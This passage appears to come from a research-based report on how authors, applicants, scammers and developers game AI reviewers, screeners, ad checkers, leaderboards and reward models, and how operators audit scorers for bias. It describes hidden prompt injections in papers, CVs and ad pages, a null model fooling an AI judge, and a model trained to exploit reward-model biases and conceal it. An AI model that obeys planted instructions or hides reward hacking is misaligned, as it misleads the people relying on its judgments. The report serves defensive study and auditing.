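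Some authors defended the practice. A professor at Waseda University in Japan told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI", since many conferences forbid reviewers to use it. The author who spoke to the Blog of the APA compared it to putting hot sauce in your own lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. This author believed that an AI-written review had led to the rejection of an earlier paper, and the editors had not assigned another reviewer. But a co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn.

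The defence is weak, though the grievance may be real. Lin points out that a genuine trap would use a neutral instruction, such as one that makes the AI review a different paper, whereas all of these instructions favoured the author. They would also make poor traps, because a glowing AI review gives the organisers no sign that the reviewer broke the rules, and the author benefits from the offence instead of exposing it. The author with the hot sauce conceded that a less self-serving instruction would have been better in hindsight, but worried that a reviewer who noticed such an instruction could easily get around it.

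### How far hidden instructions move a score

The effect of a hidden instruction depends heavily on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, with and without a hidden instruction. A doctored font showed human readers an innocuous notice at the top of the paper, while software extracted a demand for praise. The study then looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

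With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose for about three quarters of these papers at each of the three conferences tested, and 63% to 69% of them reached 8 or more. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the score rose for only 7% to 13%, and some of those increases may be ordinary variation between runs. Results for older models were erratic. GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 96% of the eligible NeurIPS 2022 papers but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. Meta's Llama 3.3 raised every eligible score at two of the conferences, but it had rated so few papers below 8 that this means little.

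In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction mattered most. An instruction at the end of a paper worked better than one at the top, and repeating it did not reliably help.

GPT-5.4's result is encouraging, but it comes from testing one blunt command. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found similar resistance in the smaller GPT-5-mini. However, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an earlier study of that model with 1,441 papers, found that although general instructions could not reshape its reviews, instructions aimed at specific fields of the review could force extreme ratings and suppress criticism. An operator who tests only the commands found in the 2025 papers may therefore approve a system that a more careful author could still steer.

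The effect of hidden instructions also depends on how the model is set up. In Lin's tests, they had no effect when the user had explicitly asked for critical comments. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several complete review systems on 50 rejected papers with planted instructions. For one system, the scores that a separate AI judge predicted from its reviews barely changed, possibly because the system passes its reviews to a second model, a meta-reviewer, that never receives the planted text. The system proposed in the study had the smallest average change, but its results varied widely between papers, so some papers may still have gained a lot.

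### What the conferences did

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the problem in 2025, after it had chosen its papers. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, a preliminary check found "a handful" of hidden instructions among the accepted papers. The organisers called this scientific misconduct and reported the authors to the conference's oversight bodies, but they let the papers stand because the meeting was about a week away. They rejected the authors' usual defence, arguing that offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to take it. It isn't known whether any of those papers was accepted because of the hidden text.

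Other organisers were less lenient. The author interviewed by the Blog of the APA had a paper rejected without review for "scientific misconduct", although the conference's rules did not yet mention hidden instructions. For 2026, ICLR classed hidden instructions as attempted collusion. If the attempt produces a favourable AI review, the reviewer is accountable as well as the author. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions over one hidden instruction, even if some co-authors did not know about it. The 2026 organisers also said they would screen ICML's submissions with software that detects such text.

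Conference organisers have also used hidden text to catch reviewers who use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML placed an invisible instruction in every submitted paper, telling any AI to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair of phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person checked every match. ICML caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were tied to papers submitted on the condition that they review in return, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers.

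This is the best available evidence that hidden instructions reach real reviews. In the organisers' tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the planted instruction more than 80% of the time. The newer GPT models tested in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* mostly ignored a demand for praise. Models may therefore have learned to distrust self-serving commands without learning to ignore commands in documents generally. The two tests used different models and methods, so this explanation is only plausible.

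NeurIPS set a similar trap in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, said he had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden text in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" for it. Both accounts can be right, but an operator who plants hidden text should be able to distinguish it from text planted by an author, and should tell honest reviewers what to do if they find any.

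### Papers rewritten to please an AI reviewer

None of these measures stops an author from writing what AI reviewers like. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on more than 500 unpublished papers. An AI agent read several AI reviews of a paper, picked out the recurring complaints and compliments, and rewrote parts of the text in response. It then collected new reviews and kept the new version only if the reviews improved. It could repeat this up to eight times. The agent could reframe the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, but could not change the data, figures, equations or results.

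Across three AI reviewers, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of papers gained at least a full point. On a smaller set of papers, the researchers compared their method with three others:

| Method | Average gain, Claude Sonnet 4 | Average gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewording of the abstract | +0.46 | +0.27 |
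| Repeated revision of the whole paper, with no aim of gaming the reviewer | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | +1.53 | +1.02 |

In the third row, an author who means no harm and just keeps revising with an AI reviewer's help would get more than half of the full gain. Under any rule against "gaming", it would be hard to distinguish this author from one who set out to exploit the reviewer.

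The most useful edits changed how the reviewer understood the work. The agent kept 49% of the rounds of edits that repositioned the paper against earlier research, compared with 28% of the rounds that included local polishing. It was also easier to gain praise than to reduce criticism. The reviewers saw greater strengths after 86% of rounds, but judged the weaknesses more harshly after 32%.

In one example, the reviewer had complained that a paper used only two datasets. After the agent described the same datasets as complementary, the reviewer listed them as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6, the lowest accepting score on the form. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments tended to level off between 5.0 and 5.5, so better presentation brought them closer to acceptance but usually wasn't enough to get them accepted.

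An author can also get results by changing much less. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text, which took about five minutes and cost about $1. Their main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI. They tried rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims. Taking the best of the three results for each paper, they found a statistically significant rise for about 38% of papers. Three tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce a false success for at most 15% of papers, so chance cannot explain the result.

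The successful abstracts raised the score by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the papers on which the method failed, so they aren't directly comparable to the 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues found. The average over all papers would be much lower. The new abstracts also worked on models and review prompts other than the ones used to write them, so an author doesn't need to know which AI a conference uses. Fresh abstracts worked better than exaggerated ones, so fact-checking would miss the most effective of the three strategies.

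*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reasonably points out that clarity is a legitimate criterion, so a score that responds to presentation is not necessarily wrong. But calling two datasets complementary does not make them better evidence, so at least the part of the gain that comes from such wording is undeserved. The paper also notes that earlier studies mostly searched for rewrites that raised scores, while it keeps those that lowered them too. Results from such searches show what a determined author can achieve, but they overstate the effect of a typical rewrite.

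Papers written by AI may get a similar advantage without anyone seeking it. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored them higher than matched human papers. The researchers took the 15 pairs with the widest gaps in favour of the AI paper and asked two people to judge each pair. The judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time. This suggests a problem but is weak evidence, because there were only 30 judgements and the pairs were chosen for being extreme.

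Conferences have no rule against better framing, and it is hard to see how they could write one, so the remaining option is to give the AI's opinion less weight. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that simply asking an AI to rewrite a paper significantly raised its AI review scores, and argues that current systems should not produce reviews at all. For 2026, the AAAI conference chose a middle course in which, according to Lin, every paper got an AI review without a score alongside the human reviews. This removes the number that these methods raise, although flattering comments could still sway a human reader.

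### Job applications

Hiring has the same two problems, but there is much less public evidence of them. Hidden text in CVs appears to be common. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding it in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, estimated that 1% of the CVs it had processed in the first half of that year contained a trick. The companies may have counted different things. Some of the hidden text may also be lists of keywords, which applicants were hiding in white text long before chatbots existed, rather than commands to an AI.

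Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a personal website with transparent, off-screen text commanding AI systems to disregard their instructions and label the site's owner as extremely qualified. Unit 42 rated the threat as medium and did not report that any employer's system had followed the command. The obvious response, which staffing companies already use, is to scan for text that a human reader could not see.

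Such a scan does not address the second problem, which is that AI screening may prefer CVs written by AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared human-written CVs with versions rewritten by language models, and found that models tended to favour their own writing. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple changes to the screening process cut the bias by more than half.

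These were simulations, and real employers also use interviews, references and human recruiters. Still, the finding is awkward for anyone running such a system, because an applicant who asks a popular chatbot to tidy up a CV has done nothing wrong and probably doesn't know which model will read it. Punishing the applicant makes no sense, so the employer or the company that supplies the screening tool has to correct the problem.

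### Adverts and the pages behind them

Advertising platforms use automated review to keep out scams, so scammers have a reason to write text aimed at the reviewer. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page that it believes is the first real example of this. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert, including commands and false claims that a compliance team had already checked it.

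The scammer hid the attempts in many ways, including zero-size text, off-screen text, encoded text and repetition in several languages. Some had labels in the code, such as a layer number and the name of the technique. The scammer seems not to have known what would work and to have tried many methods in the hope that one would get through.

Unit 42, which sells protection against such attacks, describes the case in its headline as a real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but says further down that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. Judging by public evidence, nobody else does either. The case proves only that someone tried to fool an AI ad checker.

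In its wider survey of web pages with planted instructions, attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5% of the aims detected according to its text, or 5.5% according to its chart. Instructions meant to make an AI produce nonsense were much more common, at 28.6%. The most common way of delivering an instruction, at 37.8%, was ordinary visible text, which a filter that searches only for invisible text would miss. This text was often in places where few people look, such as a page footer.

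Security tools face the same tactic. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March its researchers found scripts on the company's own hosting service with embedded instructions meant to manipulate its AI detection systems. The target was an AI screening system already in use, though not one that reviews ads.

Both companies were looking for planted instructions, so neither count would have included an advert that a scammer had reworded until it sounded compliant. The lack of such cases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Platforms would do better to check the seller, the payment page and the product to catch these adverts.

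### Leaderboards

On public leaderboards for AI models, the outsiders who optimise for the ranking are the developers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. Although the judges are people, developers face the same temptation as with an AI judge, because they can tune a model to the style that wins votes.

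In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in LMArena's leaderboard, and it took second place. Meta had released a different version to the public, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The two may have differed in more than style, but the sample conversations LMArena published show the tuned version giving long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants, and it had described this one as experimental. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its submission rules.

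Developers can also gain by entering many variants of a model and choosing the highest-rated. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated variant will appear about 20 points better than it is. That corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons with an equally good model. Even this small difference can move a model up several places where ratings are close. Fresh votes on the chosen model would remove this advantage, but not one that comes from a style voters like, because the new voters would like it too.

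Leaderboards with an AI judge are open to cruder methods. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, it achieved a win rate of 86.5% after correction for length. The reply imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, which confused the judge about which text to assess. This exploits the same weakness as a hidden instruction, and anyone who read a few of the answers would notice it. Reading the answers helps less against a model tuned to please readers.

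## Auditing a scorer for features it over-rewards

Baerends learned what gulls liked by offering them fake eggs that differed in size, colour or speckling. An operator can test a scorer similarly, by changing one feature of a text and keeping everything else the same. If the score rises by more than the change is worth to readers, the scorer over-rewards that feature. The test works on reward models, AI judges and rankers, and outside auditors can run it too because it needs no access to the model's internals.

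### The steps of a paired-edit audit

1. List the features that might raise the score. Length, lists, bold text, confident wording and statistics are good candidates, along with any tricks that have turned up in real submissions.
2. For each feature, take a few hundred ordinary texts and make a second version of each that differs only in that feature.
3. Score both versions. If the scorer compares two texts at once, show it each pair in both orders, because AI judges often favour a text for its position.
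4. Convert the difference in score to a win rate, meaning the share of contests that the edited version would win.
5. Ask people to choose between the same two versions, without telling them what changed, and subtract their win rate from the scorer's.

Suppose that adding bold headings to an answer raises its reward-model score by 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this predicts that people will prefer the edited answer to the original 67% of the time. If people are indifferent to the headings, they pick the edited answer 50% of the time, and the bias is 17 percentage points. If they like the headings and pick the edited answer 60% of the time, the bias is only 7 points. A 60% preference corresponds to a score increase of about 0.4, so in that case the scorer gives the headings about 0.3 too much.

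Many published audits skip the conversion and count how often the edited version scores higher, which can give a very different number. If the headings add exactly 0.7 to every text, the edited version scores higher in 100% of pairs, although the formula gives 67%. The count better predicts what a ranker will do, since a ranker sorts by score however small the lead. The size of the gap shows how much worse an edited text can be and still score higher. An operator should record both the count and the gap where possible, though an AI judge that only names a winner gives only the count.

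With 200 pairs, chance can shift a win rate by about 7 points either way, so an excess of 17 points is fairly clear evidence of bias, while an excess of 5 could be chance. An operator who tests 30 features should expect one or two to look biased by luck, and should retest apparent biases on new texts.

The second step is the hardest to do well. Auditors usually ask a language model to make the edits, and it may change other things too, such as correcting a typo. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite each text twice. The model first added the feature, for example by making an answer wordier, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. Both rewrites had been through the model, so its unintended changes should largely cancel out.

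### Length, formatting and confidence

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest audit of formatting, in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that contained one kind of formatting, removed it, and had several scorers choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each kind. The table shows how often some of the scorers chose the version with the formatting, counting ties as half a win.

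| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as an AI judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

These models are old by 2026 standards, so the individual figures matter less than how widely they vary. An emoji almost always helps a response with Skywork-Critic and usually hurts it with FsfairX, so an operator can't rely on somebody else's audit. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. It rewards bold text less than the original does, but rewards lists more.

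Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased scorer, which is right only if people don't care about the formatting. They also looked at votes from ordinary use of Chatbot Arena, where 7.6% of the answers people chose contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of losing ones. In GPT-4's verdicts on another benchmark, the figures were 43% and 17%. This suggests that people also prefer bold text, but less strongly than GPT-4 does, although winning answers may have been better in other ways.

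Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided that problem by collecting three human judgements on each of 100 pairs for each feature. The features were length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Across all the features, the four reward models and three AI judges they tested disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

Their results show why human votes are worth collecting. The scorers' strongest preference was for structured answers, which they chose 89.5% of the time, but people liked those answers too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. By the 50% standard alone, this preference would have been the worst bias in the study. Vagueness and jargon were much more serious, because for each feature the reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75%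 to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

The researchers also found a possible source of the reward models' preference for jargon. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference is slight and may only mean that the answers with jargon were better in other ways, but the reward models seem to have turned it into a strong preference for jargon.

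Length is the best-known bias. Developers have worked on it for years, and in some cases they have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. The oldest model performed no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded, so padding a text may lower its score from these models.

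This design is practical because it uses an answer key instead of human votes. It is also a harder test than a choice between equally good texts, since a feature that can make a wrong answer beat a right one is clearly harmful.

Confidence was a more consistent problem. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers, all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. An outside optimiser can easily exploit this preference by removing hedges.

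The same audit found that the wording of a question could change which answer a reward model preferred. The researchers took questions that each model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. An audit that varies only the answers will miss this weakness. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected every model, even though a reward model scores one answer at a time.

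### Tastes inherited from the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by training a general language model on preference data. The reward model can keep some of the base model's existing preferences.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found a way to see what reward models favor without choosing any features in advance. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of a word, and each model's vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and similar words. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and references to violent criminals and Hitler, but also to "pathologist".

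The search found that the reward models overvalued common tokens, and that asking for the worst thing instead of the best changed which words they distinguished most finely. Some also gave low scores to the names of groups such as Jews and homosexuals. The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful content, because such words often appear in abusive text. If so, a scorer could mark down an innocent page for mentioning one of these groups. But one-word answers are very different from real pages, so an operator would need to test this with ordinary texts that differ only in the group they mention.

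Two of the reward models had the same developer and the same preference data, yet the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question and word lists that psychologists had already sorted. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five relationship words and no achievement words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for the Llama-based models.

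The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave these words before any preference training. The researchers also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was durable. This is good evidence that the base model causes it. An operator who switches to a new base model should therefore repeat the audit, even if the preference data haven't changed.

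### Preferences for AI-written text

It is hard to tell whether an AI judge unfairly favours its own writing, because that writing may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by comparing only answers of equal quality. Two other AI judges scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against the others', seeing each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

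The researchers also repeated the test with pairs of other models' answers, to get a baseline for how often each model would choose a given answer when its own work was not involved. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

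A score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the three models with no clear bias, but it consistently chose its own answer in only 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline. Its choice apparently almost always changed when the order of the answers changed, so it was probably choosing by position. An operator should check for this before approving a judge as impartial.

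These results complicate the finding that AI screening tools favour CVs written by the same model. Applicants who use the employer's model may gain or lose, depending on the judge. But the two tests involve different comparisons, and a judge that prefers other models' writing to its own could still prefer any AI's writing to a human's.

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested that preference with products for sale. Language models read a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item and had to choose which to recommend. They consistently favoured the AI-written one, though only slightly on average when GPT-3.5 had written it. The researchers noticed that one of their prompts produced more overstated descriptions than the human ones, so part of the preference might have been for bigger claims. The preference remained when they tried a second prompt. The models are now several generations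 old, so a shop that uses an AI assistant should rerun the test with its own listings.

Reward models may also have subtler biases of this kind, for or against the styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, and correlated this with the scores from their five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of at least one language model. These correlations don't show that style caused the scores, since some language models also write better answers.

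### Finding features that nobody listed

An audit only tests a scorer for the features on its list. An operator can find more features by analyzing texts that the scorer has already rated. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a language model label 19 features in a large set of conversations, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, as the developers would have wanted, but eloquence also added 0.81. Finding features to test this way takes little work, but the operator still needs to confirm the result with paired edits, because eloquent answers may be better in ways that the labels don't capture.

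A language model can also propose the features to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had one suggest possible biases and test them repeatedly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, favoured made-up content and also redundant spacing, a feature few auditors would have thought to test for.

Explanations need testing because convincing ones are often wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They then added the supposedly rewarded feature to the losing answer and removed it from the winner. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations correctly predicted the effects of both edits. Slightly under half were correct on each edit alone. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests did better, at 38%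 to 48% on both edits.

From the explanations that survived, He and colleagues identified six possible biases in one reward model, including biases toward formal wording, repeating the user's details back to them, and mentioning related topics the user had not asked about. Another was toward decisiveness, which they illustrate by changing "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy". An editor would probably not notice such a change.

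Alternatively, the operator can search for text that scores well and see what it has in common. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search snippets so that an AI overview would select them. Making a snippet much longer was one of the simplest ways to get it selected. The researchers regarded this as reward hacking and made length part of the training reward because search engines strictly limit snippet length. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model to guide the search for its own failures, again without a list of features. Searches like these find text that works, but the auditor still has to determine why it does.

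### Looking inside the scorer

Operators with access to a scorer's internals can look for the features it computes. A neural network represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks these activations down into a small number of features drawn from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as an apology or a web address. Operators can then switch a feature off inside the scorer and see whether the score changes.

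*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of this method on a small reward model with seven billion parameters. The researchers extracted about 32,000 features at each of six points in the network, used a quick approximation to pick the 300 with the largest apparent effect on the reward, and switched those off one at a time. They used some of the features to find tricks that raised the score, such as adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer or telling the user that they were right and the model was wrong. Web addresses lowered the score.

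One reader of that work found a likely reason the reward model penalized web addresses. In the training data, 940 pairs had a link only in the losing answer, and 199 had one only in the winning answer. The model had learned a real but crude pattern, and it scored a fake link lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

The method left much unexplained. Switching off the relevant features usually removed only part of the difference in score, and some features that looked important, such as famous names, did not lead to a working trick. The researchers had also examined only the 2,000 training pairs with the largest differences in reward. Another reader asked whether the method worked better than looking at high-scoring answers and guessing what they had in common. The reply was that internal features help to generate guesses and can reveal when an edit has accidentally changed something else.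 That is plausible, but nobody had compared the two approaches.

A simpler tool is a *probe*, which looks for one feature that the auditor already has in mind. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's activations over hedged answers and over direct answers, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space that represents hedging. Removing that direction from the activations reduced the penalty for hedging, which is evidence that the model was using it. Similar probes worked for length and, in some models, for the position of an answer. A failed probe doesn't mean that the bias is absent. Probes did not work well for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion.

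Some researchers build readable features into the scorer from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores can be traced to a small number of such features. Even a readable feature needs further investigation. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found features linked to mathematical symbols and to words such as "remember" and "must", but does not claim that these cause good reasoning.

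Internal features may be most useful when a model's behaviour reveals little about its objective. Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal this. Simple tests of its answers failed to uncover the objective, but one internal feature was active when the model exploited the biases. Anthropic did not test whether auditors who were unaware of the objective would have recognised what the feature meant.

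### How an audit can mislead

The most common mistake is probably changing two things in one edit. Cutting an answer short may also remove its final full stop, and punctuation affects some reward models' scores. He et al. illustrate a bias towards precise statements of uncertainty by adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an answer. The edited version sounds better calibrated, but it also contains a figure that nothing in the question supports. If its score rises, the scorer may be rewarding the tone or the apparent information. A useful check is to have the same language model rewrite the text without adding the feature. If that also raises the score, the feature isn't responsible for the whole increase.

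Changing several features together can still be useful if the operator only wants to know how much presentation matters overall. *DynaCF* (2026) does this by rewriting the preferred answer in a pair to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. It then records how much that answer's lead over the other changes and whether the preference flips. Many flips indicate that the scorer depends heavily on presentation, but they don't show which features are responsible.

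An audit can also miss a bias when an AI replaces the human voters. Suppose the scorer and the AI auditor both choose the answer with bold headings 67% of the time, while people choose it half the time. The audit will show no bias, although the true figure is 17 points. Revel and colleagues found signs that models can share errors in this way. On pairs where a reward model had agreed with the human labels both before and after its final training, a separate language model agreed with those labels 86% of the time. Where the reward model had disagreed both times, the language model agreed with the labels only 34% of the time. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, so the two models could both have been right, and only new human judgements can settle that.

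The study of self-preference has the same weakness, because two AI judges decided which answers were equally good. If both underrated LongCat's answers, LongCat's preference for its own work would be partly justified. The researchers compared the AI judges' decisions with those of three human experts on deliberately difficult cases and found 79.8% agreement. This is reassuring about most pairs, but the judges could still be biased on the rest.

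Human votes are also an imperfect standard. People may choose a list because it helps them find the answer or because it makes a weak answer look organised, and a quick vote doesn't distinguish these reasons. For factual questions, it is safer to have voters check the answers first or to use questions with known answers. People may also like a feature only in moderation. A page can become more useful with two statistics but unreadable with twenty, while its score keeps rising. An audit that adds one statistic to each page would miss this, so the operator should test several amounts, including more than any honest writer would use.

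Finally, a scorer can pass an audit after a repair and still be easy to exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty. The model had learned to exploit another feature once longer answers no longer earned a higher reward.

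Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably distinguish a repair that removed a bias from one that moved it to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every text. The difference appears only in the new texts that people or models produce when they optimise for the repaired scorer. The researchers recommend generating such texts and measuring several features in them, including length, confidence and flattery, as well as whether the answers are correct. None of the 30 published repair methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone.

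## Stress-testing a ranker with optimised text

A stress test measures how much outside optimisers could gain by combining whatever features help, whereas a paired-edit audit tests one feature at a time. The tester picks an item in a list, edits its text to push it up the ranking, and records how far it rises. Most published tests of this kind use language models to rank products or web pages.

### Setting up the test

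The tester first decides how much access to the ranker the imagined optimiser has. Someone with the ranker's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how each small change to a text would affect its ranking. This requires weights that are public, stolen or available to an insider. Someone with query access can submit text and see where it ranks, much like a seller who keeps asking a public shopping assistant the same question. Someone with neither can only rewrite the text in a style that seems likely to help. For most commercial rankers, query access is the realistic worst case.

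An optimiser may have a model's weights without knowing the ranking prompt the platform gives it. The tester should score every edit under the same prompt, preferably the one the platform uses.

Rankers, like AI judges, can favour an item because of its position in the list. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by shuffling each list into ten orders and taking the median of the tested item's ten ranks. They used the same ten orders before and after the item was edited. If the ranker left the item out of its answer, they ranked it one place below last.

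The result is a normalised rank gain:

gain = (old rank − new rank) / (list length − 1)

An item that moves from 8th to 2nd in a list of ten gains (8 − 2) / 9, or 0.67. A move from last to first scores 1, and a fall gives a negative number. An average gain of 0.179 in lists of ten means a climb of 0.179 × 9, or about 1.6 places.

How large a gain of 0.179 is depends on which items the tester promotes. If the tester promotes every item in a list in turn, the average starting place is the middle, so even an edit that always moved the item to first place would average only about 0.5, and 0.179 is more than a third of that maximum. A tester who promotes only the last item can reach 1, and will probably report larger gains for the same edits. Reporting how often an edit moves an item to first place is therefore also useful, particularly for an assistant that recommends a single product.

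### How much access helps

Nimase and colleagues compared 15 published methods on 729 items from 83 lists, most of them lists of products. Their main ranker was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and they tried the same edited texts on three other language models. Three methods used the main ranker's weights to find a string of characters to add to an item's description. Ten had a language model rewrite the whole description once in a fixed style, for example with more statistics or a more authoritative tone. Another had a language model add one persuasive passage without feedback. The last was a query-based search, in which a language model wrote many passages, tried them on the ranker and developed the most successful ones.

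The table shows the average gain for some of these methods. It includes a cross-encoder, a more traditional ranker that scores each item separately against the query.

| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best string optimised on Llama's weights | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| One persuasive passage, no feedback | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
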